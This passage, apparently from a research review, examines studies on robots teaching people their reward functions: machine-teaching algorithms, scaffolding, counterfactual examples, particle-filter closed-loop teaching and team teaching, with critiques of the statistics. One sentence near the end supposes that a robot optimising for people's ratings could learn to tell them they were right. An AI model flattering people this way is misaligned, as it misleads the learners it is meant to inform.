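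The written explanations are more useful here. The two groups that had to explain themselves wrote 363 explanations, which two people sorted into five types. On the explanations that both of them sorted, they agreed 78% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Narayan then classified each participant by the type of explanation they gave most often.

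| Type | What the explanations mention | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | features, their costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| Procedural | the task or the instructions | 4 |
| Understanding | being confused or confident | 3 |
| Imitation | earlier demonstrations and tests | 2 |
| Other | anything else | 1 |

Fifteen of the 25 people mostly reasoned about rewards, and their reasoning was more detailed than that of the people who headed for blue squares. One explained that fetching the green shape (the disguised charger) would add too much distance to be worth it, which is the kind of trade-off the robot makes. Narayan concludes that the results validate the assumption that people learn a robot's policy by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

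That is too strong, because the demonstrations may have encouraged people to think in terms of trade-offs. They were chosen to bring out one trade-off after another, using a method that assumes learners infer weights. Asking people to explain why a route is wrong probably encourages the same kind of thinking. Nobody knows how the control group reasoned, because they didn't have to write anything. But the study does show that many people can reason about a robot's trade-offs when the lesson encourages it, whereas Lage and colleagues' gridworld experiment had only shown that some can find its goal.

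### Does thinking about rewards lead to better predictions?

People who wrote about rewards predicted the robot better in both studies. In Narayan's study, they did better than the other types on both tests, except that the one person in the "other" category sometimes beat them. But the study had only two imitators, so it provides very little evidence about how reward reasoning compares with copying.

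People who think about rewards may just be more attentive or better at puzzles, and would have predicted well anyway, so their success doesn't show that thinking about rewards helps. Narayan acknowledges that people who lean towards this kind of reasoning may simply be better at the task. Success could also affect how people explain their predictions afterwards. In Lage and colleagues' study, someone who had spotted that the program always headed for blue could say so at the end, while someone who had looked for a goal and failed to find one might say that they had compared colours.

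The simulations give some reason to think that reasoning about rewards itself helps. In the gridworld, the reward learner outperformed the imitation learner when both had suitable examples, and boredom can't explain the difference because both were programs. Knowing where a path leads is an advantage in that task. In the HIV and PAC-MAN tasks, the imitation learner predicted more actions correctly, so any benefit for people probably depends on the task as well.

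I suspect both explanations are partly right, but we can't tell from either study how much each contributes, because participants chose their own way of reasoning. An experiment could randomly assign half the participants to work out what each kind of square is worth and the other half to find the most similar example. If the first group predicted better on new maps, we could attribute the difference to how they reasoned. Some participants would ignore the instructions, so it would help to also ask them to explain their predictions.

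### Choosing examples for someone who copies

Researchers in machine teaching usually assume that the learner infers rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) still describes an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model as the typical student. For such a learner, the best examples show the robot choosing between options with nearly equal rewards, like the delivery robot's short and long detours.

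The best examples for someone who copies depend on how they get from the examples to a new case. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, worked out the answer for one idealised learner. Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning in which a program learns directly which action goes with which state. Their learner gives each action a score, w·φ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest score. If it sees action a in state s, it keeps only the weights for which

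w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b

This looks much like the inequality for the exact learner, but φ(s, a) describes only the current state and action. The exact learner instead uses μ(s, a), which adds up features over everything the robot will do afterwards. The weights here are therefore a rule for choosing actions rather than rewards, and this learner never plans.

As in SCOT, the teacher removes the redundant inequalities and looks for the fewest states that reveal the rest. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A greedy search is fast but may need more examples than the minimum, by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of actions.

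Their example is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player should take the diamond with the most edges, and if there is a tie, the one furthest to the right. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule:

- On one board, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. The player takes the first, so one extra edge must count for more than five slots.
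- On the other, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the player takes the one on the right, so being further right must count for something.

These are close calls too, but two examples are enough only because the learner already knows that the slot and the number of edges matter, and applies the resulting rule to every board without error. A person who could do this would be inferring a rule, even if it wasn't a reward function, and we might hesitate to call that copying.

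Someone who copies by overall similarity, as the Gaussian random field does, needs more examples, spread over the situations that person will meet. In Lage and colleagues' gridworld simulations, the imitation learner always did better with a larger set. Close calls can even confuse such a learner. The delivery robot's two usual demonstrations look almost the same but have opposite outcomes, so a copier has no basis for predicting what the robot will do on a map halfway between them.

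An exact learner who sees the robot go round the wide patch of mud learns that 3m is at least 4, so m is at least 1.33. The short detour has already shown that m is at least 2, so SCOT would drop this demonstration as redundant. But for someone who copies, it is the most useful of the three, because it shows what the robot does when there is a lot of mud. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is teaching could include it anyway, though this would bore some people slightly. This is another reason to value coverage, since seeing every strategy helps both people who copy and people who infer rewards.

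Alternatively, the robot could test how the person is reasoning by asking them to predict its route at the wide patch before showing it. A wrong answer alone might mean that the person underestimates m, the robot's penalty for mud. But if they correctly predict that the robot will take the short detour, then say it will drive through the wide patch, no value of m fits both answers, because the first requires m to be at least 2 and the second at most 1.33. That person is probably copying, or has made a planning error.

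## Which example should come next?

Brown and Niekum's SCOT algorithm would teach an exact learner m, the delivery robot's penalty in steps for each mud square, using only the two examples that involve three mud squares. These set tighter limits on m than the short and long detours, which the algorithm would skip.

Someone meeting the robot for the first time may learn very little from these two examples. They have to notice that three squares are at stake, count the steps on both routes, and divide. If they miscount, they will get the wrong limit, and nothing else in the lesson would correct it.

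Lee and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the most informative examples are also the hardest to learn from. In their first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three domains: package delivery, a choice between two goals, and a task where picking up a skateboard reduces the penalty for each step. One group saw SCOT's demonstrations. The other two groups saw the same number of demonstrations, but with medium or low information, which would leave an exact learner with a larger area of possible weights. Everyone then drew the robot's route on six new maps per domain.

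An exact learner would have done best with SCOT's examples, but people drew the right route 61% of the time with those, 65% with moderately informative ones and 67% with the least informative. The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and each group had only 18 people, so this doesn't show that SCOT's examples are worse. It does suggest that the extra information helped people little.

A very short lesson may also discourage people from thinking about rewards. Two people sorted 47 optional comments from this study and a second one, in which participants saw five demonstrations per domain. About 32% of the comments in the first study described reasoning about rewards, compared with 68% in the second. However, few participants left comments, and the instructions had already told everyone that the robot weighs features.

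### From easy examples to hard ones

Scaffolding is a term from education for help that brings a task within a learner's reach, for example by simplifying it at first. Lee and colleagues applied the idea by starting with demonstrations that narrow the weights only a little. They built each sequence like this:

1. Run SCOT and save its demonstrations for the end of the lesson.
2. Sort all possible demonstrations by the area of weights each would leave. In the delivery domain there were 25,600.
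3. Group them into clusters with similar areas and use only every other cluster, so that consecutive examples differ noticeably in how much they reveal.
4. Pick one demonstration from each of those clusters, and show them from the largest remaining area to the smallest.

SCOT's demonstrations come last, even if one of them leaves a large area on its own. That demonstration may still set one very tight limit, which would make a looser example shown after it redundant.

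The second study had 108 participants in three groups. One group saw the examples from easy to hard, one saw them from hard to easy, and one saw only highly informative examples. Overall, the three groups did equally well (p = 0.98). The order seems to have made no difference, since both groups that saw a mixture of examples drew 89% of the easy routes and 69% of the medium ones correctly. The group that saw only highly informative examples scored slightly lower on these, at 85% and 62%, but drew 46% of the hard routes correctly, compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard group (p = 0.05).

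The paper is unclear about how different the two orders were. It reports that one group saw the other's sequence in reverse, but also that every sequence ended with SCOT's demonstrations. If the second statement is correct, only the two or three examples before those demonstrations changed order. Lee's thesis repeats only the first statement.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people did better when the tests resembled the examples, which could mean that some people were copying. They also doubt that the remaining area is a good measure of how difficult an example is for a person. Their robots could "exit", or give up on the task, if finishing it wasn't worthwhile. Demonstrating an exit often leaves half of the sphere of possible weights, so by that measure it looks like an easy first lesson. But people in pilot tests found exits hard to understand. Lee thinks this was because they were trying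 to work out how the robot would finish the task and hadn't considered that it might not.

### Making the difference easy to see

Two examples can also be hard to compare because too much changes between them. A person can see why the robot changed its route if the second map just adds one patch of mud, but probably not if the start, the destination and six other patches have moved as well.

The second study therefore varied the visuals too. For half of the participants, the algorithm chose maps as similar as possible to the previous one and, among those, the one with the least clutter, such as mud far from the robot's path. For the other half, it did the opposite. Participants who saw the clear sequences got 45% correct on hard tests, compared with 31% for those who saw the cluttered ones (p < 0.001). There was no significant difference on easy or medium tests. Nobody saw unoptimised visuals,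 so the gap may reflect the harm of bad visuals as much as the benefit of good ones.

People nevertheless found that the clear sequences were more puzzling and took more effort. They couldn't replay earlier demonstrations, and some thought they had seen the robot do two different things on the same map. In later studies, participants could look back at earlier demonstrations.

Lee later checked these results by domain. On hard tests with the skateboard, clear visuals raised the score from 33% to 62%, and informative examples led to a score of 61%, compared with 39% for the easy-to-hard sequence. Neither effect was significant in the delivery or two-goal domain. The best evidence that presentation matters therefore comes from a single task, so applying the result to other robots is risky.

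### What did the person expect to see?

The 2021 method also doesn't account for what people have already learned. If the robot shows the short detour twice, the method rates both showings as equally informative. In 2022, Lee and colleagues changed this by comparing each demonstration with the route the person was likely to predict.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead considers one changed action at a time, after which the robot follows its own policy again. In Lee and colleagues' drawing, the robot drives through mud to save four steps. One alternative with a single changed action avoids the mud at first and crosses it later, but no reward weights would make that route the best. Someone who has just seen the short detour expects the robot to go all the way round the mud.

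Whether a one-action change leads to the route the person has in mind depends on the map. In the simplified long-detour environment, the detour takes eight steps. After one step onto it, a robot would lose 7 points by carrying on and 8 by turning back, so it carries on, and standard IRL considers the full detour. If the detour took ten steps, the robot would lose 9 points by carrying on and still only 8 by turning back, so it would turn back.

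| Route | Steps | Mud squares | What the learner concludes by comparing it with the robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's route: straight | 4 | 1 | – |
| One-action change: step aside, then turn back | 6 | 1 | steps don't earn the robot anything |
| The person's prediction: all the way round | 10 | 0 | m is at most 6 |

On this map, one-action changes never give an upper limit for m, so standard IRL underestimates how much the person could learn. Standard IRL can also overestimate how much they learn. For example, someone who thinks the robot gives little weight to avoiding mud would expect it to drive straight through, and learns nothing when it does. Lee and colleagues add that people tend to consider only a few alternatives, whereas standard IRL tries every action in every state along the route.

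### Choosing the most surprising example

The 2022 method starts from B, the region of weights the person might believe. In the study, B initially contained all weights that penalise steps, since people probably assume that a robot is trying to be efficient. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a sample of weights from B. Each is a guess at what the person believes.
2. For every demonstration the robot could give, work out the route that someone with each of those weights would predict.
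3. Turn the difference between the robot's route and each predicted route into an inequality on the weights.
4. Work out how much of B would satisfy all the inequalities for that demonstration.
5. Show the demonstration that would leave the smallest area, and make what is left the new B.

If v is one of the sampled weights and ξ_v is the route that someone who believes v would predict, the inequality in step 3 is

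w·(φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ_v)) ≥ 0

This is the same half-space that the exact learner uses, except that the alternative route is the person's own prediction. If they predict the robot's route correctly, the bracket is zero and the example rules nothing out. Because the method draws a new sample each time, it can make finer distinctions as B shrinks. The teacher in Huang's simulations used the same 1,000 candidates throughout.

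For example, suppose someone has seen only the short detour and has concluded that m is at least 2. With only mud and steps to consider, B is about 26.6 degrees of the circle. The robot could show any of these next:

| Mud squares at stake | Extra steps to go round | What the robot does | New limit | Degrees left | Area before ÷ area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | goes round | m is at least 2.67 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
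| 1 | 6 | drives through | m is at most 6 | 17.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | drives through | m is at most 4 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 10 | drives through | m is at most 3.33 | 9.9 | 2.7 |

The method would pick the last one. A human teacher might prefer the third, which has only one mud square and almost the same map as the example the person has just seen.

A weakness in the method's scaffolding is that the rule in step 5 doesn't limit how surprising an example can be. It picks the most surprising example available, then looks for the next most surprising. Lee's thesis, however, describes the ideal example as neither too easy nor too hard for what the learner currently believes.

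Lee explains that the method scores examples by the ratio of the two areas because the difference between them could hide how much someone had learned about one uncertain feature. That can't affect which example comes out on top, though. The area before the demonstration is the same for every candidate, so the largest ratio and the largest difference both belong to the one that leaves the least. It could matter for a rule that looks for an example with, say, 70% of the maximum gain. (The stopping rule in the 2022 pseudocode also has a slip. It waits for the ratio to reach 0, but an example that teaches nothing has a ratio of 1. The thesis corrects this in one place and leaves it in another.)

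Lee and colleagues also tried feature scaffolding, which teaches one trade-off at a time. The delivery robot would first show examples involving only mud and steps, then only recharging and steps, and finally all three. A stage can't teach a single weight, because demonstrations show only how large the weights are relative to each other. Within each stage, the method above chooses the examples. The number of stages grows exponentially with the number of features, so a robot with many features would need a shortcut.

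### What makes a question hard?

In 2021, Lee and colleagues needed questions of varying difficulty to test what people had learned. They measured each question's difficulty by the area covered by all the weights that lead to the correct route. If that area is large, a person can be quite wrong about the weights and still answer correctly. The measure worked well. Across both studies, participants got 89% of the easy questions right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones, and they were less confident about the harder questions.

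But a question can be hard for one person and easy for another. The 2022 measure therefore counts only weights the person might believe. Its difficulty score is 1 divided by the overlap between those weights and the weights that lead to the correct route.

The two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. For example, someone who has seen only the short detour might be asked about two new maps with the same step counts as the short and long detours. The table assumes that neither mud nor steps earn the robot anything.

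| Question | Correct answer follows if | Share of all weights (2021) | Share of this person's beliefs (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | m is at least 2 | 30% | 100% |
| Long detour | m is at most 4 | 84% | 47% |

The short detour is the harder question by the 2021 measure but the easier one by the 2022 measure. The 2022 ranking makes more sense for someone who has just seen the answer.

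The 2022 study didn't really test this advantage. When choosing the questions, Lee and colleagues assumed that all participants would have the same beliefs and would know which features the robot likes and dislikes. Participants got 86% of the easy questions right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, much the same pattern as in 2021. The paper doesn't report whether the new measure predicts errors better than the old one on the same questions.

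Neither measure includes the difficulty of planning a route. When few weights give the right answer to a question, the two best routes tend to score almost the same, so someone who knows the correct weights can still go wrong by miscounting a step. Mistakes on these questions also tend to have little regret, for the same reason.

### Harder examples, mixed results

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people in 2022 and kept the data from 212. The domains were delivery, a grid with two kinds of penalty tile, and a more complicated version of the skateboard task. Participants saw five examples for delivery, five for the tiles, and seven for the skateboard.

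The study had four groups, whose examples came from either the counterfactual method or a version of the 2021 method, each with or without feature scaffolding. In each domain, all four sequences would have led an exact learner to the same final area of possible weights.

Averaged across the feature-scaffolding conditions, people answered more hard questions correctly with counterfactual examples (44% against 37%, p = 0.048) but fewer easy ones (83% against 90%, p = 0.002). Each person answered six questions of each kind, so each difference is about 0.4 of a question per person. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.49).

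People who saw counterfactual examples also reported more mental effort. They watched each demonstration slightly more often, 1.23 times on average instead of 1.15, and took almost a fifth longer over each test. Lee and colleagues think the first few examples may have been too far from what people expected. They also think the extra effort may be what helped with the hard questions, since people had to revise their beliefs.

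Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.18), perhaps because three features are few enough to learn together. The results for the separate groups complicate both conclusions.

| Examples | Feature scaffolding | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Median effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |
| Counterfactual | no | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
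| 2021 method | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| 2021 method | no | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |

Only the group that saw counterfactual examples without feature scaffolding did worse on easy questions. The group that saw them with scaffolding did as well as anyone on easy questions, scored highest on hard ones, and reported more effort than the others. The averages therefore wrongly suggest that the people who worked harder were the ones who did badly on easy questions.

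Surprising examples may work better when they concern one trade-off at a time. A person who expects a detour and sees the robot drive through mud can then attribute this to the mud, without wondering about the charger. This would explain why feature scaffolding seemed to have no effect when results were averaged across example types. On easy questions, it went with a 16-point gain for counterfactual examples but a 3-point loss for the others. However, the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and the advantage on hard questions was small.

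Without feature scaffolding, the counterfactual method would have needed fewer examples than the other conditions. To keep the number equal, the researchers had it choose examples with 70% of the maximum gain in the delivery and skateboard domains. They did not change the method this way for the group with scaffolding, so the modification may explain some of the trouble the group without scaffolding had. But it also made the steps smaller than the method would normally have taken, so if large steps were the problem, the unmodified version might have done even worse.

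The final area was the same for all four groups, so it can't explain why one of them did so much worse on easy questions. A teacher who judges a lesson only by the area it leaves would have rated all four lessons equally good.

### Surprise as a reward

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein take a similar approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They also choose examples that differ from what a person expects, but their learner never rules anything out completely. It updates its beliefs about the reward with Bayes' rule, assuming that the robot usually takes good actions.

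The teacher draws a sample of reward functions R₁, R₂, … from the learner's current beliefs. It then scores each action a it could show in state s:

score(s, a) = P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, Rᵢ)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the action under the robot's true reward, R*, and the bottom is the probability the learner currently gives it. The score is high if the robot is likely to do something the learner doesn't expect. The teacher treats these scores as rewards in a separate planning problem and looks for the path with the highest total, so the path may pass through low-scoring states to reach a high-scoring one.

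Suppose the learner's sampled beliefs about mud are m = 3, 6 and 12. For simplicity, each route is a single action whose probability depends on e raised to its reward. On the long-detour map, the robot has a 73% chance of driving straight through, but the learner gives this only a 28% chance, so the score is 2.6. On the short-detour map, the robot has a 73% chance of going round and the learner gives this a 90% chance, so the score is 0.8. The teacher therefore prefers the long-detour map.

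As written, the formula doesn't require the robot to show its best action. An action with a 1% chance under the true reward and a 0.1% chance under the learner's beliefs scores 10. A teacher following the formula might demonstrate something the robot almost never does, which could mislead someone who takes it as typical.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method only on simulated learners. They report that these learners ended up with more accurate beliefs and lost less reward than with baseline demonstrations, and illustrate this with a small grid that has three goals of different value. They leave experiments with people and a comparison with existing machine teaching methods for future work. Like the 2022 method, their teacher relies on its own simulation of what the learner believes. Because it doesn't ask the person anything, it can't detect whether that simulation has gone wrong.

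## Should the robot test people while it teaches them?

A robot that fixes its examples in advance has to assume that the person learns the intended lesson from each one. Suppose the delivery robot shows someone the short detour, and they decide that it went round the mud to look at something on the way. If the robot were using Lee and colleagues' 2022 method, it would still record that this person believes m is at least 2. It would then pick the most informative example for someone with that belief, in which it drives through three squares of mud to avoid a ten-step detour. Someone who had understood the short detour would now put m between 2 and 3.33, but the person who misunderstood it is more likely to conclude that the robot doesn't mind mud at all. The robot can't detect the misunderstanding, so it keeps choosing examples for someone who understood the short detour.

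In *Closed-loop Teaching* (2024), Lee and colleagues suspect that the lesson in their 2022 study may have moved on before people were ready. In that study, people taught with counterfactual examples did worse on easy questions, which depended on the earlier examples. This explanation fits the results only partly, because the drop occurred only in the group without feature scaffolding. Still, if the robot had asked people between examples to predict its route, it would have found out who was confused.

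### When an answer contradicts the lesson

A test answer carries the same kind of information as a demonstration. If a person draws the route ξ̂ when the robot would take ξ*, their answer makes sense under the weights for which

w·(φ(ξ̂) − φ(ξ*)) ≥ 0

A demonstration of ξ* would have ruled out this half-space. For example, the person learns from the short detour that m is at least 2. If the robot then asks about another map with a two-step detour and the person drives straight through the mud, their answer implies that m is at most 2.

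An exact learner can believe both only if m is exactly 2, which is unlikely. If the lesson had also included the eight-step detour around three squares of mud, which shows that m is at least 2.67, no value of m would fit. The teacher's model of the person would then contain no beliefs, so the teacher couldn't work out what the person expects and would have no basis for choosing the next example.

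Lee and colleagues replaced their exact model of the learner with a probabilistic one that can hold conflicting evidence. If the teacher instead discarded the older of two conflicting inequalities, it could be wrong, because the person may only have miscounted. The probabilistic model also fits the finding that people infer rewards only approximately.

### A cloud of possible beliefs

The new model is a particle filter, a method roboticists often use to track a robot's position. Each particle is one guess about a hidden quantity, with a probability attached. Here the hidden quantity is what the person believes, so each particle is a set of reward weights the person might have in mind.

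After a demonstration or a wrong test answer, the teacher multiplies each particle's probability by a likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let μ be a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary of the half-space and points into the side that fits the evidence. Apart from a constant, the likelihood of a particle w is

- 1 if μ·w ≥ 0
- e^(κμ·w) if μ·w < 0

All particles on the side that fits are equally likely, just as they are for the exact learner. On the other side, the likelihood falls exponentially with distance from the boundary but never reaches zero. The number κ sets how fast it falls. Lee set it to 2 because that seemed to give a good balance between signal and noise. (The constants printed in the paper don't quite make the two sides meet at the boundary, although its text explains that they should. The figures below follow the text.)

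Suppose the teacher ignores the charger and has four particles that differ only in m. The person sees the short detour, then wrongly drives through the mud on a similar map.

| m | Probability at the start | Likelihood of the demonstration | Probability after it | Likelihood of the wrong answer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.17 | 6% | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.53 | 20% | 1 | 26% |
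| 3 | 25% | 1 | 37% | 0.75 | 38% |
| 6 | 25% | 1 | 37% | 0.56 | 28% |

For m = 1, the weights for mud and steps, scaled to length 1, are (−0.71, −0.71). The vector μ for the short detour is (−0.45, 0.89). Their dot product is −0.32, so the likelihood is e^(−0.63), or 0.53.

An exact learner would have ruled out 0 and 1 after the demonstration and 3 and 6 after the answer, leaving no possible values. The particle filter still has all four. It treats one wrong answer as weak evidence and still gives about two-thirds of the probability to values above 2. In this small example, the person would have to make the same mistake three times before the teacher thought they probably put m below 2.

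The filter also gives much higher likelihoods to wrong beliefs that exaggerate the penalty for mud than to ones that understate it. After the long detour, which shows that m is at most 4, the belief that the robot will never cross mud still has a likelihood of 0.62. After the short detour, the belief that the robot has no penalty for mud has a likelihood of only 0.17. The difference arises because all the large values of m lie close together on the circle of possible weights. It isn't based on any finding about people, and it's unclear whether people are slower to give up one kind of error than the other.

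After many updates, a teacher with only a few thousand particles can also end up with most of the probability on a handful of them, which leaves hardly any detail about the region that matters. The teacher tracks the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Four equally likely particles have an effective size of 4, and after the demonstration in the table it is about 3.2. When the effective size falls below a threshold, the teacher draws a new set of particles from the more likely regions and adds a little random noise to each.

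Sometimes an answer conflicts so badly with the model that almost every particle becomes unlikely. The teacher then resets by scattering new particles across the half of the sphere that fits the answer. Lee borrowed this from the "kidnapped robot problem", in which someone moves a robot and the robot has no record of the move. The robot does better to search the whole map again than to adjust its old estimate.

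To choose an example, the teacher picks 25 well-spread particles and uses them as the sampled beliefs in the 2022 method. Planning routes for every possible belief while a person waits would take too long, so Lee computed the best policies for 2,500 sets of weights beforehand and matched each particle to the nearest set.

### From lesson to test and back

Lee and colleagues divide what the robot has to teach into knowledge components, a term from education research for a single concept, fact or skill. Here, each one is a limit on the weights, such as "a mud square is at least as bad as two steps". Related components form a lesson, so the upper and lower limits for mud belong together. The teaching then goes as follows:

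1. The robot shows demonstrations for one lesson, each adding one new limit where possible.
2. It gives a diagnostic test for the lesson, in which the person draws its route on a new map.
3. If the answer is right, the robot starts the next lesson.
4. If the answer is wrong, the robot immediately shows the correct route for comparison. It then gives a remedial demonstration of whatever the person missed, followed by a remedial test.
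5. If the person gets that test wrong too, the robot gives feedback and another test, and repeats this until they get one right. It gives no more demonstrations in this lesson.

Three ideas from education shaped this design. The small steps in the demonstrations are meant to stay within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks just beyond what a learner can already do. The robot switches to tests alone after a second failure because people learn more if they spend part of their study time answering questions, a finding known as the testing effect, which Lee and colleagues take from a 2006 review by Roediger and Karpicke. The robot corrects errors immediately because research suggests that people learn better when they hear about them straight away.

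Remedial demonstrations are as uncluttered as possible, so that the person can see what matters. Tests include distracting objects and look unlike the demonstrations, so that the person can less easily pass by remembering a similar picture. But clutter can also cause mistakes in someone who has the right weights, and the robot would then teach them something they already know.

What the person missed depends on their answer, and it may not be one of the limits in the lesson. Suppose the lesson taught that m is between 2 and 4, but on a new map the person takes six extra steps to avoid one mud square. That route makes sense only if m is at least 6. The robot now needs to show that m is less than 6, which is a looser limit than the one it just taught and probably easier to grasp.

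This diagnosis assumes that every mistake comes from a wrong belief about the weights. On the earlier map with a charger beside the mud, a person could know all three weights and still go round the mud because they hadn't thought of the best route. The robot would infer that they think the penalty for mud exceeds the value of a recharge by at least two steps, when it is actually half a step smaller. The feedback might help anyway, since it shows them the route they missed. But the particle filter would now hold a false estimate of their beliefs, and the robot would choose the remedial demonstration to correct a belief they don't have.

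### What happened when people took the tests

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and analysed data from 204. They compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group:

- With no loop, people watched a fixed sequence of demonstrations.
- With tests and feedback, they also took a diagnostic test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they got it wrong.
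- With the full loop, they also got remedial demonstrations and tests.

All participants learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard robot, with abstract shapes in place of the objects, and then drew each robot's route on six new maps. The skateboard is harder to understand because its value depends on how far away it is and how far the robot still has to travel afterwards.

The diagnostic tests caught many errors. Of the 70 people who went through the full loop, 69 got at least one diagnostic test wrong, and a fixed sequence would have continued without addressing their errors. The researchers excluded the one person who got every test right, who had seen no remedial teaching, and another who had needed an unusually large number of tests.

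The table shows the average regret on the final tests. Lee and colleagues didn't report all the figures for individual robots, so the ones marked "about" are worked out from the averages they did report.

| Teaching | Both robots | Skateboard | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0.42 | 0.62 | about 0.22 |
| Tests and feedback | 0.29 | about 0.40 | about 0.17 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.33 | about 0.15 |

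The full loop led to 43% less regret than no loop (p = 0.027). About four-fifths of that improvement came from the skateboard. There wasn't much room to improve with the delivery robot. A step adds about 0.21 to regret there, so people taught without a loop had regret equivalent to about one step per test, and those taught with the full loop had regret equivalent to about 0.7 of a step.

The 2024 paper reports only regret, but Lee's thesis reveals that the researchers first looked at how often people drew exactly the right route, and found no significant differences. They then chose regret, sensibly, because it is a finer measure and can pick up improvements that a right-or-wrong score misses. But choosing a measure after another one shows nothing makes a false positive more likely, and doubling the p-value to allow for two measures would put it at 0.054. If the effect is real, the loop's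 clearest benefit was smaller errors in the routes people got wrong.

### Tailoring, or just practice?

Lee and colleagues take the difference between the full loop and no loop as evidence that tailoring teaching to the person is important, but their intermediate group makes this hard to conclude. People in that group, who had tests and feedback but no remedial teaching, got 0.13 of the 0.18 reduction in regret. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of either other group, so the study doesn't show whether tailored examples add anything to ordinary tests with feedback.

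Practice could explain part of the benefit too. Both groups with tests spent some of the lesson drawing routes, which is what the final test required, while the group with no loop only watched. The tested groups may have become better at planning routes, or at using the interface, without learning more about the weights. Lee and colleagues would welcome some of this, because they included tests partly for the testing effect. But a simpler robot could provide this practice without a particle filter, by asking everyone the same questions and showing them the correct answers.

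Researchers could isolate the effect of tailoring by pairing people up. One person in each pair would go through the full loop, and the other would get the same demonstrations and tests regardless of their own answers. If the first person learned more, it would be because the material was tailored to their own mistakes.

Lee and colleagues gave each group the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard, so the full loop didn't win simply by including more interactions. Tests probably take longer than demonstrations, though, so the groups may not have spent equal time. The researchers also had to run the full loop before the other two groups to find the median. This means people can't have been randomly assigned to the full loop, and those who signed up earlier may have differed from those who signed up later.

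*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* later reused the lessons from this work but doesn't settle whether tests help, because every group took tests.

### People can't tell how well they have been taught

Between the lesson and the final tests, participants rated how well they understood the robot. The three groups gave similar ratings (p = 0.41). They also gave similar ratings when asked after each demonstration or test whether it had improved their understanding (p = 0.22).

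People could tell which robot was harder to predict. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the delivery robot at 3.90 and of the skateboard robot at 3.34, and they did make more serious errors with the skateboard. But those who had learned more from a better lesson didn't feel that they understood more.

One possible reason is that tests make people aware of their errors. Someone who has watched 22 demonstrations without having to predict anything may feel quite confident. Someone who has learned more may feel less confident after getting three tests wrong, so both could easily give the same rating.

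People may also misjudge which parts of a lesson are useful. While piloting her study, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A test that proves someone wrong is usually more useful to the teacher, because it shows what to teach next. A robot that relied on ratings to improve its lessons might gradually learn to tell people they were right.

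This is a good argument for testing people instead of asking "Do you understand?", but it also means that they may not appreciate the tests. With the skateboard, people who had only tests and feedback found the lesson significantly less usable than those with no loop (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006). The score combines three questions about how frustrating, confusing and taxing the lesson was. Several people in the tests-and-feedback group wrote that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may find it frustrating to learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further help. They report no significant difference in usability between the full loop and either of the other groups.

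### Teaching several people at once

A robot often has to teach several people, and they won't all make the same mistakes. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a team has to build shelters after an earthquake, with help from a robot that fetches supplies. The robot can't cross much rubble and sometimes needs to recharge. The team has little time to learn these limits, so everyone watches the same demonstrations and takes the same tests.

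The robot keeps a particle filter for each person, but it needs a single belief to base its next example on. Jayaraman and colleagues tried four: the belief of whoever knows least, the belief of whoever knows most, and two that describe the whole team. Of the two team beliefs, the "common" belief favours weights that fit everybody's answers, and the "joint" belief favours weights that fit at least one person's answers.

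Suppose two people take a test on a map with a two-step detour, and only one of them correctly goes round the mud. With the likelihoods from the table above, m = 3 gets 1 for the correct answer and 0.75 for the wrong one. The common belief uses the product of the two, 0.75, and the joint belief uses the larger, 1. Every value of m fits one of the two answers, so the joint belief doesn't change. It stays wide because it keeps each value until everyone has ruled that value out, which is why it led to the most informative demonstrations in the simulations.

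Jayaraman and colleagues simulated 300 teams of three, made up of novices, proficient learners or a mixture. A demonstration moves about 70% of a novice's belief to the side that fits it, and 81% of a proficient learner's. The researchers estimated these shares from the data of people in an earlier closed-loop study. With κ = 2, the share is 70%, so Lee's teacher in effect treated everyone as a novice. The simulated learners also improved with feedback, more when it corrected an error than when it confirmed a right answer.

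Teaching the team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 for teaching the members one after another. This saves the robot time, but it isn't clearly better for the people. If the 17.1 rounds are split evenly, each person taught alone needs only 5.7, because nobody has to wait for a slower teammate. The teams taught together ended up with slightly more knowledge (0.64 against 0.59, where 1 means that all of a learner's belief fits the robot's policy), but the difference was not significant.

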